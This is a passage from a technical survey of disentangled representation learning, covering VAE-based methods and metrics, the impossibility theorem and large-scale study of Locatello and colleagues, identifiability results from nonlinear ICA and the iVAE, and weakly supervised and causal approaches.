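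Locatello and colleagues explain the difference in the same terms. The gap and the SAP score penalise a factor that is spread over several latents, but not a latent that combines several factors, while DCI disentanglement does the reverse. The scores can easily differ on the rotation of a shape, because the β-VAE of Higgins and colleagues stored it in two latents that resembled a sine and a cosine. A score that requires one latent per factor will be lower for this model, even though two coordinates are a sensible way to describe an angle.

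The disagreement also occurs in trained models. Locatello and colleagues compared a FactorVAE and a DIP-VAE trained on Shapes3D, a dataset of artificial pictures of a solid object in a coloured room. The FactorVAE had the higher mutual information gap, 0.66 against 0.33, but the DIP-VAE scored higher on DCI disentanglement, 0.94 against 0.77. The two models looked about equally disentangled to the eye, with the DIP-VAE perhaps slightly more so.

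Across all the models in their study, the scores correlated strongly with one another on dSprites and two of its variants, except for modularity and, to some extent, a score based on interventions. The correlations were mild on the other data sets. The β-VAE and FactorVAE scores correlated especially strongly, whereas Kim and Mnih had found only a modest correlation between them. The mutual information gap and DCI disentanglement also correlated especially strongly.

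Part of the disagreement comes from the tables used to compute the scores. In one Shapes3D model, the object's colour and size were the most entangled factors according to the boosted trees, while mutual information gave the viewing angle and wall colour. When Locatello and colleagues computed the gap, the SAP score and DCI completeness from the same table, the three agreed closely. They recommend the DCI calculation, ideally with both kinds of table.

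The scores also need many labels. When Locatello and colleagues computed them twice, they were stable with 10,000 labelled examples but much less so with 100. These methods are meant for people with unlabelled photographs, who cannot compute the scores at all.

### Discrete latents and sharper decoders

Neither the β-VAE nor FactorVAE reliably captured shape in Kim and Mnih's tests on dSprites. Kim and Mnih attributed this partly to the latents' bell-curve distribution, which suits quantities that vary smoothly, while shape has three separate values. *Disentanglement with Factor Quantized Variational Autoencoders* (2024) replaces each continuous latent with one that takes one of a fixed number of discrete values, and keeps FactorVAE's discriminator to make the latents independent of each other.

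Latent quantization, a related method by Hsu and colleagues, restricts each latent to a few learned values and strongly penalises large weights in the network. Ten latents with five values each still allow nearly ten million (5¹⁰) combinations, but the decoder has to reuse the same few values of a latent across many images, which encourages each value to keep a consistent meaning. Their later method, Tripod, combines quantization with two penalties. One discourages dependence between the latents, and the other discourages a latent from altering the effect that another has on the image, much as a penalty on interactions keeps a model close to additive.

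Other researchers have replaced the decoder with a diffusion model, which generates an image by removing noise in many small steps. It can produce sharp images even from latents that contain little information, because it has learned what plausible details look like. This eases the conflict between disentanglement and image quality, but a sharp image is then weaker evidence that the latents specify everything in it.

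Work on the original objective has continued as well. *Disentangling Granularity* (2025) starts from the β-TCVAE and repeatedly divides the total correlation into smaller terms. A standard identity for four latents gives the flavour of such a division:

TC = I(z₁; z₂) + I(z₃; z₄) + I(z₁, z₂; z₃, z₄)

The first two terms measure dependence within pairs, and the last measures dependence between the pairs. A designer could weight them differently, for example to let the two coordinates of an angle depend on each other while keeping them independent of colour. Whatever the weights, all the terms are zero for a code like the one that mixed colour and shape in the four-image example.

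### Faces, chairs and a robot arm

Photographs rarely come with a complete list of the factors that produced them, so the researchers relied on latent traversals for CelebA, a collection of 202,599 photographs of celebrities. They encoded a photograph, changed one latent while holding the others fixed, and looked at how the decoded picture changed.

With β = 250, the β-VAE of Higgins and colleagues had latents for emotion, hairstyle and the angle of the head. In an ordinary VAE, the latent for angle also changed emotion, gender and the presence of glasses. But one factor they list for the β-VAE runs from an elderly man to a younger woman, so it combines age with gender. The β-VAE also failed to isolate sunglasses, whereas InfoGAN sometimes isolated them.

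Chen, Li and colleagues report finding 15 attributes in CelebA with the β-TCVAE, including baldness, face width and skin colour. Their own labels show that moustaches and glasses shared one latent, and that smiles and shadows shared another. Some attributes appeared only when a latent moved in one direction, which left the other direction free for something else. Without true factors to compare against, researchers cannot use a score to judge whether 15 partly mixed attributes are better than a shorter, cleaner list.

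Traversals are useful for spotting a failure, as Kim and Mnih say, but they are subjective and reveal little about how a method will do on another training run. Chen, Li and colleagues saw differences between runs on artificial images, where scores were available. The best half of their β-TCVAE runs did relatively well, but others could still perform poorly.

On images of computer-modelled chairs, Burgess and colleagues found latents for viewing angle, size and the style of the legs and back, but could not say exactly which factors a disentangled model should have. The β-VAE could also recombine factors. Higgins and colleagues used it to produce an armchair on the round base of an office chair, a combination that did not exist in the data.

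Factors in photographs are also seldom independent. Moustaches are far more common on men, so separate latents for moustaches and gender would be correlated, and a penalty on total correlation would push the model away from them. Concept whitening has the same difficulty with airplanes and sky. Chen, Li and colleagues tested a mild version of this problem by changing how often each combination of two head angles appeared in a set of artificial faces. The β-TCVAE could still separate the angles, but did so less often when some combinations were more common than others. Kim and Mnih call their own definition of disentanglement simplistic because it allows neither correlated factors nor broader factors that contain narrower ones.

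MPI3D offers a middle ground, with real photographs of a robot arm. Researchers controlled the arm's position and the object it held. Locatello and colleagues trained VAEs on it that clearly captured most factors, but the objects are small and their shapes were sometimes hard to make out in the reconstructions. SmallNORB, a set of photographs of toys, was harder still. When Locatello and colleagues replaced the black background of dSprites with patches of Munch's *The Scream*, the models failed to capture the shape at all, although the underlying factors were the same.

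## The impossibility theorem and the large study of disentanglement methods

In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) proved that independent latent factors always have many entangled alternatives that fit the same unlabelled images equally well. They also trained more than 12,000 models to test how reliably existing methods find the right factors.

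### The theorem

Suppose that at least two latent variables, z₁ to z_d, are independent, so that their joint density is the product p(z₁)p(z₂)…p(z_d). The theorem says that there are infinitely many invertible functions f, from the range of z onto itself, for which

P(f(z) ≤ u) = P(z ≤ u) for every u

∂fᵢ/∂uⱼ ≠ 0 for every i and j, almost everywhere

The first line means that the new variables f(z) have the same distribution as the old ones. The second means that changing any one of the old variables changes all of the new ones, except at points with a total probability of zero.

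Two latents are enough to see why. Let z₁ be an object's position and z₂ its size, each following a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Rotating them by 45° gives

ẑ₁ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2 and ẑ₂ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2

The joint density of z₁ and z₂ is proportional to exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2), which depends only on the distance from the origin. A rotation preserves that distance, so ẑ₁ and ẑ₂ are also independent with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, but each mixes position and size equally. Rotating by any angle that isn't a multiple of 90° also mixes them, so there are infinitely many alternatives.

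With more latents, the proof uses a reflection that mixes them all. For three, one such reflection produces

(z₁ − 2z₂ − 2z₃)/3, (−2z₁ + z₂ − 2z₃)/3 and (−2z₁ − 2z₂ + z₃)/3

Each has a variance of (1 + 4 + 4)/9 = 1, and the covariance between any two is (−2 − 2 + 4)/9 = 0.

Most distributions change when rotated. A uniform distribution on a square, for example, becomes a uniform distribution on a diamond. The proof handles these cases by converting the latents to normal variables first:

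1. Replace each latent's value with its percentile, using a function g.
2. Replace each percentile with the value at that percentile of a normal distribution, using a function h.
3. Rotate or reflect the results with a matrix A.
4. Undo the second step, then the first.

In symbols, f(u) = g⁻¹(h⁻¹(A h(g(u)))). Suppose two latents are uniform between 0 and 1 and have the values 0.9 and 0.5. The corresponding normal values are 1.28 and 0. The 45° rotation turns both into 0.91, and converting back gives 0.82 and 0.82. If the second latent rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the transformed values become 0.77 and 0.86, so changing one latent changes both of them. The transformed pair is still uniformly distributed on the square.

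A decoder that generates images from position and size can also generate them from ẑ₁ and ẑ₂ if it first rotates ẑ₁ and ẑ₂ back. The two models then generate every image with the same probability. A method trained only on images must learn the same latents whichever model generated the images, so its latents must be entangled with respect to at least one of the two models, however many images it is trained on. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020), in *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, contrast this with learning from labels, where even a simple nearest-neighbour classifier converges on the right answer as the data grow.

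Statisticians had published a similar result in 1999 about recovering independent signals from a nonlinear mixture. Locatello and colleagues say their main addition is to explicitly construct latents that are completely entangled with the original ones. Additive models have a related problem, since under concurvity the data don't determine how to divide an effect between curves.

### What the theorem leaves open

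The theorem applies to arbitrary data and a learning method that favours none of the models that fit equally well. Real methods have inductive biases, meaning that the network's structure, the objective and the training procedure lead them to favour some models over others. Locatello and colleagues say that disentanglement may therefore still be possible in practice. It requires a bias that leads training to one solution, and data for which that solution is the true one.

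The β-VAE of Higgins and colleagues separated position from scale on dSprites. This is consistent with the theorem because the model must have had a bias that suited those images, but the same bias may not suit photographs of skin lesions. The theorem covers only independent latents, although Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for dependent ones.

### Twelve thousand models

To find out how well the existing biases work, Locatello and colleagues trained six methods (β-VAE, capacity annealing, FactorVAE, β-TCVAE and the two versions of DIP-VAE) on seven data sets. They used six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds for each method on each data set, which made 12,600 models in total. The seeds set the starting weights and other random choices in training. All the models used the same convolutional architecture with ten latents, and the researchers measured disentanglement with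 six scores. They estimate that repeating the work would take about two and a half years on one graphics processor.

Locatello and colleagues later extended the study to more than 14,000 models in *A Sober Look*. They added the robot-arm photographs of MPI3D and a seventh score, which is based on interventions.

Stronger penalties generally made the randomly drawn latents less correlated, as intended, but often made their means more correlated, especially in the β-VAE and β-TCVAE. The exception was the version of DIP-VAE that penalises covariances between the means.

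### Method, penalty strength and seed

No method was consistently best. The choice of method explained 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores, averaged over metrics and data sets. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the remaining 41%. A run with a good seed and a poor penalty strength often scored higher than one with a poor seed and a good penalty strength.

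These averages hide large differences. The table breaks down the variation in one score, DCI disentanglement, for each data set in the 2019 study. Noisy dSprites has random noise in the background, and Cars3D contains images of computer-modelled cars.

| Data set | Method | Added by penalty strength | Seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 41% | 36% | 23% |
| Coloured dSprites | 39% | 41% | 20% |
| Noisy dSprites | 21% | 21% | 58% |
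| *Scream* dSprites | 50% | 24% | 26% |
| Cars3D | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Shapes3D | 21% | 57% | 22% |
| SmallNORB | 71% | 18% | 11% |

For this score, the seed accounts for 27% of the variation on average, compared with 41% overall. The method matters most on SmallNORB, while the penalty strength matters most on Shapes3D. The shares also depend on which strengths the researchers tried, since a narrower range would have reduced the variation due to strength. The seed clearly matters a great deal, but the 41% figure is specific to this study's setup.

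The extended paper repeats the figures of 37% and 59%, but its table gives averages of about 43% and 64%. Most of the increase comes from the new score, which varied little between seeds. Without that score, the averages are 38% and 60%.

Locatello and colleagues acknowledge several limits of their study. Their images were mostly synthetic, with a few independent factors whose values were equally common. They tried only one network design and didn't vary the number of latents. They also used batches of 64 images for every method, whereas the original β-TCVAE experiments used 2,048. Some methods might have done better with other settings.

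### Choosing a model without labels

Because results vary so much between seeds, a developer could train many models and keep the best. But computing disentanglement scores requires labels, and a developer who had labels could use them in training. Locatello and colleagues therefore looked for ways to choose a model without labels.

The study found no penalty strength that worked well everywhere. It also compared the disentanglement scores with quantities that need no labels, such as the reconstruction error, the KL penalty and the total correlation. These correlated somewhat with the scores, but not consistently across the data sets.

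A third possibility was to find good settings on a labelled data set such as dSprites and reuse them elsewhere. To test this, the researchers repeatedly chose the method and strength that scored best in one situation. Each time, they compared a model trained with those settings and a new seed to a randomly chosen model. The table shows how often the model with the chosen settings did at least as well.

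| How the new situation differed | 2019 study | Extended study |
|---|---|---|
| Only the seed | 80.7% | 81.9% |
| Different score | 62.6% | 62.1% |
| Different data set | 59.3% | 59.6% |
| Different score and data set | 54.9% | 52.7% |

Chance alone would give at least 50%, because ties count as successes. Reusing settings on a different data set is therefore only slightly better than picking a model at random. Good settings transferred well between dSprites and its coloured version, but a developer with unfamiliar photographs has no similarly close data set to tune on. Even with ideal settings, the developer still wouldn't know which random seeds had produced good models.

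Locatello and colleagues mention a heuristic by Duan and colleagues that selects models by their stability, and suggest exploring it further. A developer could measure agreement between runs without labels, but selecting for it could still favour the wrong latents if the same bias leads most runs to the same entangled solution.

### Learning from fewer examples

Researchers had argued that disentangled representations would make later tasks easier to learn. If one latent already measures size, a classifier should need few examples to learn what "large" means. Locatello and colleagues tested this by training logistic regression and boosted trees to predict the true factors from each model's latents. They measured efficiency as

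accuracy with 100 examples / accuracy with 10,000 examples

Accuracies of 60% and 80%, for example, give an efficiency of 0.75.

Models with higher disentanglement scores were not reliably more efficient. The clearest exception was Shapes3D, where models with a high mutual information gap or DCI disentanglement did better with boosted trees. This is likely because each split in a tree uses a single latent, so trees benefit when one latent holds one factor. Logistic regression uses weighted sums of latents, which can undo a rotation, so disentanglement should help it less.

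The ratio can be misleadingly high for a representation that has lost most of the information about the factors, because even 10,000 examples don't help. This happened with some models trained by capacity annealing on the *Scream* images.

Disentanglement did correlate with higher accuracy on the versions of dSprites and, to some degree, on Shapes3D. Locatello and colleagues caution that the disentanglement scores may partly measure how much information the latents contain, which would raise accuracy whether or not the factors were separate. They also note that few of their models were well disentangled, so a study of better-disentangled models might find a benefit.

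Locatello and colleagues were more positive about disentanglement in the extended version, citing two newer studies. One found that disentanglement can reduce the unfairness that an unobserved sensitive attribute, such as a person's sex, causes in predictions. The other found that models with disentangled representations needed fewer examples to learn to reason about how factors changed over a sequence of images. Both tasks depend directly on keeping the factors apart, unlike predicting each factor from all the latents. Locatello and Olivier Bachem worked on the original study and both newer ones, so the change of emphasis reflects new results more than a disagreement between research groups. The benefits applied only to some notions of disentanglement, including those that DCI disentanglement and the FactorVAE score measure.

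### Why a VAE prefers some axes

If rotated latents fit equally well, as the theorem implies, then even a modest tendency for latents to line up with the true factors needs an explanation. Burgess and colleagues had suggested that this happens because the encoder sets the noise separately for each latent. *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* (Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius, 2018) gave this explanation a mathematical form.

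They first proved that rotating the latents doesn't change the value of the idealised VAE objective. A diagonal posterior restricts the encoder to independent noise for each latent. This keeps the computation simple but breaks the symmetry, because a rotation would turn most kinds of independent noise into correlated noise, which the encoder can't produce.

In their example, a decoder turns two latents into three outputs:

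(x, y) → (4x + y, −3x + y, 5x − y)

Noise with standard deviations σ_x and σ_y causes an expected squared error of

(4² + 3² + 5²)σ_x² + (1² + 1² + 1²)σ_y² = 50σ_x² + 3σ_y²

When the latents are fairly precise, a fixed KL penalty effectively fixes the product σ_xσ_y. The error is then lowest when its two terms are equal, at 2√(50 × 3) = 24.5 times that product. If the latents are rotated by 45°, the coefficients become 30.5 and 22.5, and the lowest error is 52.4 times the product. The unrotated axes are better because x affects the outputs far more than y does.

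Turning the original axes by about 5° makes the effects of the two latents exactly perpendicular and lowers the error to 23.2 times the product. Rolínek and colleagues prove that this preference for perpendicular effects also holds locally for nonlinear decoders, under assumptions that their experiments largely support. The preference resembles principal component analysis, which also finds perpendicular directions of greatest variation. A VAE will therefore find position and size if they change the pixels in perpendicular directions and by unequal amounts. If the true factors have overlapping effects, the same preference leads the VAE away from them.

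To test the explanation, Rolínek and colleagues removed the restriction and let the encoder add correlated noise. The table gives a disentanglement score adapted from the mutual information gap. The two artificial data sets each embed a square in a higher-dimensional space, one by a linear map and the other by a nonlinear map.

| Model | dSprites | Linear map | Nonlinear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.33 | 0.99 | 0.73 |
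| β-VAE with correlated noise | 0.12 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| Ordinary autoencoder | 0.09 | 0.71 | 0.59 |

Without the restriction, most of the advantage over an ordinary autoencoder disappeared. This is good evidence that the diagonal posterior supplies the bias the theorem requires. But 0.33 on dSprites is far from perfect, and the results still depend on the seed, with a standard deviation of 0.15 between runs.

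### When the factors are correlated

All these results assume independent factors, which makes the problem easier than it usually is. Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020), in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, give the example of height and foot length. We can imagine either changing alone, but tall people tend to have long feet, so a model may combine the two into a single latent for size.

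Träuble and colleagues prove that a VAE's usual prior encourages entanglement. If the true factors are correlated but the prior makes the latents independent, only an entangled model can match the distribution of the data exactly. For example, a model with separate, independent latents for height and foot length would generate too many tall people with small feet.

For example, suppose the two measurements are normally distributed with mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.6. The latents

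(height + foot length)/√3.2 and (height − foot length)/√0.8

are independent with variance 1, so they fit the prior perfectly. They are also what whitening the two measurements can produce. A model with one latent per measurement loses at least 0.22 nats of log-probability per image by comparison, and 0.83 nats if the correlation is 0.9. With independent factors, entangled and disentangled models can fit equally well. With correlated factors, the best fit rules out disentanglement.

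This result concerns the best possible fit, and a method's other biases might still outweigh it. Träuble and colleagues tested this by training 4,260 models with the same six methods as Locatello and colleagues. They correlated pairs of factors, such as object size and viewing angle in Shapes3D, and left the others independent. Of 180 models trained on the most strongly correlated version of Shapes3D, even the one with the highest DCI disentanglement score mixed size and angle in two of its latents. One latent followed the main trend, along which size and angle rise together, and the other followed the direction across it, much like the sum and difference above.

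This weakens the case for using disentanglement to make predictions fairer. If a sensitive attribute is correlated with a relevant one, the model may store both in the same latents, so deleting those latents to remove the sensitive attribute would also discard useful information. Träuble and colleagues found that a few labels could correct the latents after training, and that weak supervision, such as pairs of images that share some factors, could help during training.

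*Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (2021) shows that even when every factor is labelled, a model can't store correlated factors in independent parts of its representation. If one latent reproduces height and another reproduces foot length, the latents must be as correlated as the measurements. Forcing them to be independent removes information and reduces performance. The paper instead proposes making the latents conditionally independent. Among people of the same height, for example, the height latent should carry no further information about the foot-length latent. Models trained this way performed better when the correlation changed.

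### The advice in the commentary

Locatello and colleagues conclude that it is unclear which method a practitioner should use, and that choosing good settings and runs seems to matter more. They see an overall need for supervision, and recommend using labels or knowledge of which images belong together, where available, instead of relying on unlabelled images alone. They also ask researchers to state which biases their methods depend on, and to look for findings that hold across many data sets before competing for the highest score on one.

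## Conditions under which hidden factors can be recovered

The impossibility theorem of Locatello and colleagues shows that many different sets of latent variables fit unlabelled images equally well, so recovering the true factors requires extra assumptions or extra data. The oldest results on when this is possible come from independent component analysis (ICA), whose basic theorem dates from the 1950s. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023) review the theory in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*.

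A model is identifiable if no two settings of its parameters produce the same distribution of data. For example, suppose a computer simulates a coin by drawing a hidden number from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and shows heads if the number is at least zero. The settings μ = σ = 1 and μ = σ = 2 give heads with the same probability, about 84%, so no number of tosses can distinguish them.

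### Linear and nonlinear mixtures

ICA assumes that the observations are weighted sums of independent hidden components, as when several microphones record several speakers. This is written x = As, where A is an invertible matrix. Whitening the observations determines A except for a rotation or reflection. Concept whitening resolves the same ambiguity with labelled examples. If the components are normally distributed, the data cannot resolve it, because rotating or reflecting the whitened components leaves their distribution unchanged.

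Non-normal distributions do reveal a rotation. Suppose two independent components are each −1 or 1 with equal probability, so their joint values form the four corners of a square. After a 45° rotation, the new components are still uncorrelated, but whenever one is √2 or −√2, the other must be 0. This dependence shows that they are not the original components. In practice, ICA looks for the directions in which the data look least normal, because a sum of independent variables tends to be closer to normal than the variables themselves. It recovers the components up to their order, sign and scale, provided at most one of them is normal.

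Independence is not enough to recover the hidden components when the mixing can be any smooth invertible function. Darmois showed why in 1952, and Hyvärinen and Pajunen generalised his argument in 1999. For example, one can replace each person's foot length with its percentile among people of the same height. The percentile is evenly spread at every height, so it is independent of height, and height and the percentile together still determine both measurements. Starting from foot length instead, or from any mixture of the two measurements, gives an equally valid pair of independent components. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) calls this outcome absurd, because any observed variable could count as one of the hidden components. Knowing the components' distributions doesn't help, because each component can be transformed to have any distribution.

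Darmois's construction treats the observations as independent draws from one distribution. Ordered observations carry more information. Suppose two hidden signals are independent of each other at every delay, both have variance 1, and their correlations with their own previous values are 0.9 and 0.1. After a 45° rotation, each new signal has a covariance of 0.4 with the previous value of the other, which reveals the mixing. If both correlations were 0.9, this covariance would be zero and could not reveal the rotation. Hyvärinen and colleagues credit Sprekeler and colleagues (2014) with probably the first proof for general nonlinear mixing, which requires the signals to differ in how they correlate with their own past. Later proofs replaced that requirement with conditions on how strongly each signal depends on its past and how far it is from normally distributed.

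### A prior that changes with an observed variable

Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, brought this theory to the VAE. Their identifiable VAE, or iVAE, needs a second observation u alongside each data point x. This auxiliary variable can be the segment of a time series, a class label or almost anything else that changes the distribution of the latents. An ordinary VAE has one prior for all the data, whereas the iVAE has a prior for each value of u:

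p(z|u) = p(z₁|u) × p(z₂|u) × … × p(zₙ|u)

The latents must therefore be independent among data points with the same u, but they can be correlated overall. For example, if two latents each have variance 1 within two equally large segments, and both have mean −1 in one segment and 1 in the other, their correlation over all the data is 0.5. The iVAE is less restrictive than methods that require independence over all the data, but u has to account for the whole correlation. Age would not be enough to account for the correlation between height and foot length, because the two remain correlated among people of the same age.

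Each p(zᵢ|u) belongs to an exponential family, a class that includes the normal distribution and many others:

p(zᵢ|u) = Qᵢ(zᵢ)/Zᵢ(u) × exp[λᵢ₁(u)Tᵢ₁(zᵢ) + … + λᵢₖ(u)Tᵢₖ(zᵢ)]

The functions Q and T are the same for every u, the numbers λ change with u, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. A normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ² needs only one term (k = 1), with T = z² and λ = −1/(2σ²). If the mean also changes, k = 2 and the T functions are z and z².

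### Two segments and a rotation

Suppose two normal latents, z₁ and z₂, have mean 0. Both have variance 1 in the first segment, and their variances are 1 and 4 in the second. The 45° rotation from the impossibility theorem turns them into (z₁ − z₂)/√2 and (z₁ + z₂)/√2, whose covariance is half the difference between the original variances. In the first segment this is (1 − 1)/2 = 0, so the rotation can't be detected. In the second it is (1 − 4)/2 = −1.5, so the rotated latents are dependent, which violates the prior's assumption of independence. A rotation by any angle a produces a covariance of magnitude 1.5 × |sin 2a| in the second segment, which is zero only at multiples of 90°, where the rotation only swaps the latents or flips their signs.

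Changing only the means would not have helped. If both variances stay at 1 while the means go from (0, 0) to (3, 0), the rotated latents have means of about 2.1 each in the second segment and zero covariance in both segments. Khemakhem and colleagues prove that normal latents can't be separated if only their means change, so a class label that only shifts each factor's mean is not enough to recover normal factors.

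The theorem also rules out nonlinear alternatives, but it requires nk + 1 distinct values of u, which is three for two latents with changing variances. The changes in λ from the first value to the others must also be linearly independent. In the example, the second segment changes λ by (0, 3/8). A third segment with variances (4, 1) changes it by (3/8, 0), which satisfies the condition. A third segment with variances (1, 9) does not, because the first latent's variance would be the same in all three segments.

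The condition is sufficient but not always necessary. Without it, recovery can fail. For example, if a third latent has variance 1 in every segment, as the first does, a model can rotate the two into each other, and the rotation can't be detected from the data.

The proof compares two models that fit the data perfectly in every segment. Leaving out observation noise, which needs a separate step, it runs as follows:

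1. Write the log-density of an observation in each segment as the log-prior of its latents plus a term for how much the mixing function stretches space at that point.
2. Subtract the first segment's equation from each of the others. The stretching term is the same in all segments, so it cancels.
3. What remains are nk linear equations in the functions T. With enough variation between segments, the two models' values of T must be linear functions of each other.
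4. Under further smoothness conditions, and if more than the means change, this linear function can only match each latent in one model with a single latent in the other.

The iVAE thus recovers the latents up to their order and a separate transformation of each. A latent for size might decrease as objects get larger, or change quickly among small objects and slowly among large ones. The latents are also unlabeled, so a person still has to find out which one represents size.

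Training uses the ordinary VAE objective with the new prior. It reaches the right answer if the data is unlimited, the optimiser finds the best solution, and the encoder can represent the exact distribution of the latents given x and u. The usual encoder, which has independent noise for each latent, may not meet the last condition.

### Tests on artificial signals

Khemakhem and colleagues generated five normally distributed signals in 40 segments of 1,000 samples, with variances that changed randomly between 0.5 and 3 across segments. They mixed the signals into five observed variables with a four-layer network and added a little noise. To score each model, they matched each learned latent to a true signal and averaged the correlations. The iVAE scored above 95%, while an ordinary VAE, a β-VAE and a β-TCVAE failed to recover the signals.

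The data suited the theorem, which needs only six segments for five latents with changing variances. None of the three rival models had a prior that depended on the segment. The test therefore shows how much the extra variable helps, and that training can find the solution the theorem describes. It does not show that the iVAE would beat a β-VAE on data without a suitable u.

They also compared the iVAE with time-contrastive learning, in which a network learns to classify each observation by its segment. In theory, a perfect classifier has to learn how the hidden signals change, and its last hidden layer then contains the same functions T up to a linear transformation. The iVAE was slightly better on ordinary data. When one observed variable had a very different average in each segment, the classifier could identify the segment from that variable alone. It then classified well without separating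 the signals, while the iVAE still separated them. Good accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a classifier has found the underlying factors, even when a perfect classifier would find them in theory.

In the published version, Khemakhem and colleagues also claimed that the theorem covers discrete data, but the proof contained an error and they withdrew the claim. The proof requires observations that determine the latents behind them, and a yes-or-no observation can't determine continuous latents. The iVAE did better than an ordinary VAE on artificial discrete data, so recovery may still be possible for such data even though the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

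### Pairs of images and a few labels

Even without segment labels, we know that consecutive frames in a video of a robot arm are similar. In *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020) assume that two images share some factors while the other k take new random values. They prove that knowing k, without knowing which factors changed, is enough to recover independent continuous factors up to their order and a separate transformation of each.

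For example, suppose the only factors are an object's position and size, and exactly one changes in each pair. If a model's latents are rotated mixtures of the two, a change in size alone moves both latents. The model then produces two changes where there should be one, so it cannot match the distribution of pairs. The theorem also requires that, for every factor, there are two kinds of pair whose sets of shared factors overlap only in that factor. If size and colour always changed together, a model could not learn to separate them from the pairs.

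Their algorithm does not require k. It encodes both images with a β-VAE and measures, for each latent, the KL divergence between the two encodings. Latents whose divergence is below the midpoint between the smallest and largest values count as shared, and the model replaces their two encodings with an average. With divergences of 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 3.1, the midpoint is 1.575, so only the last latent counts as changed. The rule always treats at least one latent as shared, so it is wrong if everything in the scene has changed.

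Locatello and colleagues trained more than 15,000 models on five data sets, including photographs of a real robot arm. They report that pairs of images were enough to learn disentangled representations reliably and to choose good models without any labels for the factors. This removes the main practical obstacle in the earlier study of 12,600 models, which was telling good runs from bad ones. Shu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees*, had already worked out when matched pairs, ranked pairs and labels for some factors do and don't guarantee disentanglement, but their results for pairs assume that we know how the two images are related.

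A few ordinary labels can also help, though the evidence for this is experimental. *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels* (2019) found that very few labels, even imprecise ones, were enough to choose good models from a set trained without labels. Adding the labels to the training objective worked better. Labels for only some of the factors were also useful. Disentanglement scores computed from 100 examples had been unstable in the larger study, but choosing a good model requires less precision than measuring its score.

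### Limits on the mixing function

Without labels, pairs or segments, recovering the factors requires assuming more about how they produce the data. Horan, Richardson and Weiss (2021) prove in *When is Unsupervised Disentanglement Possible?* that non-normal independent factors are recoverable if the mixing is a local isometry. Under a local isometry, a small step of a given size in the factors moves the data by the same distance, whatever the step's direction and starting point. Rolling up a sheet of paper is a local isometry because it bends the sheet without stretching it. Unrolling the sheet recovers its coordinates up to a rotation or reflection and a shift, and linear ICA can then find the right axes.

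In their experiments, a method that directly searched for isometric, non-normal factors consistently found the correct ones on many curved surfaces. Standard deep autoencoders did not, though encouraging them to preserve distances helped. The isometry assumption allows nonlinear mixing only if the data have more dimensions than the factors, as images do. Hyvärinen and colleagues show that with equal dimensions, a mixing function that preserves all small distances has to be linear.

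Even simple images can violate this condition. Moving a white square one pixel to the right changes 20 pixels if the square is 10 pixels wide and 40 if it is 20 pixels wide. The same step in position therefore produces a greater distance between the two images when the square is larger, and no fixed rescaling of position corrects this.

The effects of moving and growing are still perpendicular. Moving right brightens one edge and darkens the opposite one, while growing evenly brightens both, so the products of the two effects at the two edges cancel. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) claims that the factors can be recovered if their effects are perpendicular and they are independent, with at most one normally distributed. It presents this as a challenge to the impossibility theorem, but the two results are compatible, because the theorem allows any mixing function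 and requiring perpendicular effects excludes most of them. The new result may also explain why VAEs often succeed on artificial images, since Rolínek and colleagues found that VAEs tend to learn latents with perpendicular effects.

### Interventions and causes

Causal representation learning looks for latents that are also causally related, so that a person could ask what would happen if one of them changed. Interventions are a natural source of information here. For example, an experiment that acts only on the second latent could produce the change in variances from (1, 1) to (1, 4).

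*Learning Causal Representations of Single Cells via Sparse Mechanism Shift Modeling* (2022) builds on the iVAE for measurements of individual cells. Auxiliary variables can leave the latents mixed by a linear transformation. Under a sparse mechanism shift, each change in conditions affects only a few latents, which can narrow the set of possible latents. If one treatment acts only on the first of two latents and another only on the second, then after a 45° rotation both treatments appear to act on both latents. The unrotated version needs two effects instead of four. This reasoning depends on specific treatments, so a drug that disturbs the whole cell would help little.

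Recovered latents can also show which of two observed variables causes the other. If x₁ causes x₂, then x₁ depends on a random disturbance n₁, and x₂ depends on x₁ and a second disturbance n₂. Of the four pairs of a variable and a disturbance, only x₁ and n₂ are independent. Monti and colleagues (2019) used nonlinear ICA to recover the disturbances and tested all four pairs for independence. The result is inconclusive unless exactly one pair is independent.

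Khemakhem and colleagues applied this method to brain scans of one man, taken on 84 consecutive days. Each day counted as a segment, with 518 measurements of six regions in and around the hippocampus. Nobody knows the true disturbances, so they checked the causal links against anatomy. Two of the links found with the iVAE were anatomically impossible as direct connections but could be indirect effects. Some of the links found with time-contrastive learning could not be explained as indirect effects. This is modest support from one person, and the days differed without any intervention.

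### Chosen concepts and language models

A user who wants only a few concepts does not need to recover every latent. In the example with three latents, only the second one's variance changed, and the rotations that could mix the first and third do not affect it. Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Interpretable Concepts*, formally define a concept and prove that concepts can be recovered from sufficiently diverse data. They tested the approach on synthetic data and large language models. Recovering selected concepts is closer to concept whitening than to full disentanglement.

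*Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* (2025) lists several obstacles to applying causal methods to language models. Predicting the next word is a different objective from finding causes, and internet text is not divided into clear conditions to compare. Most causal methods also assume fewer latent variables than observed ones, while a language model probably represents more concepts than it has units in a layer.

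Sparse autoencoders are a post-hoc method that describes each hidden state of a trained network as a sum of a few features, chosen from a list that is longer than the number of units in the layer. They raise the same question of whether the features are unique. Suppose a layer has two units and three features, each with its own direction in the plane. If only one feature is active at a time, the data lie along three lines, which give the feature directions. If any two features can be active together in any amounts, the points can fill the plane, and sparsity no longer identifies the three directions.

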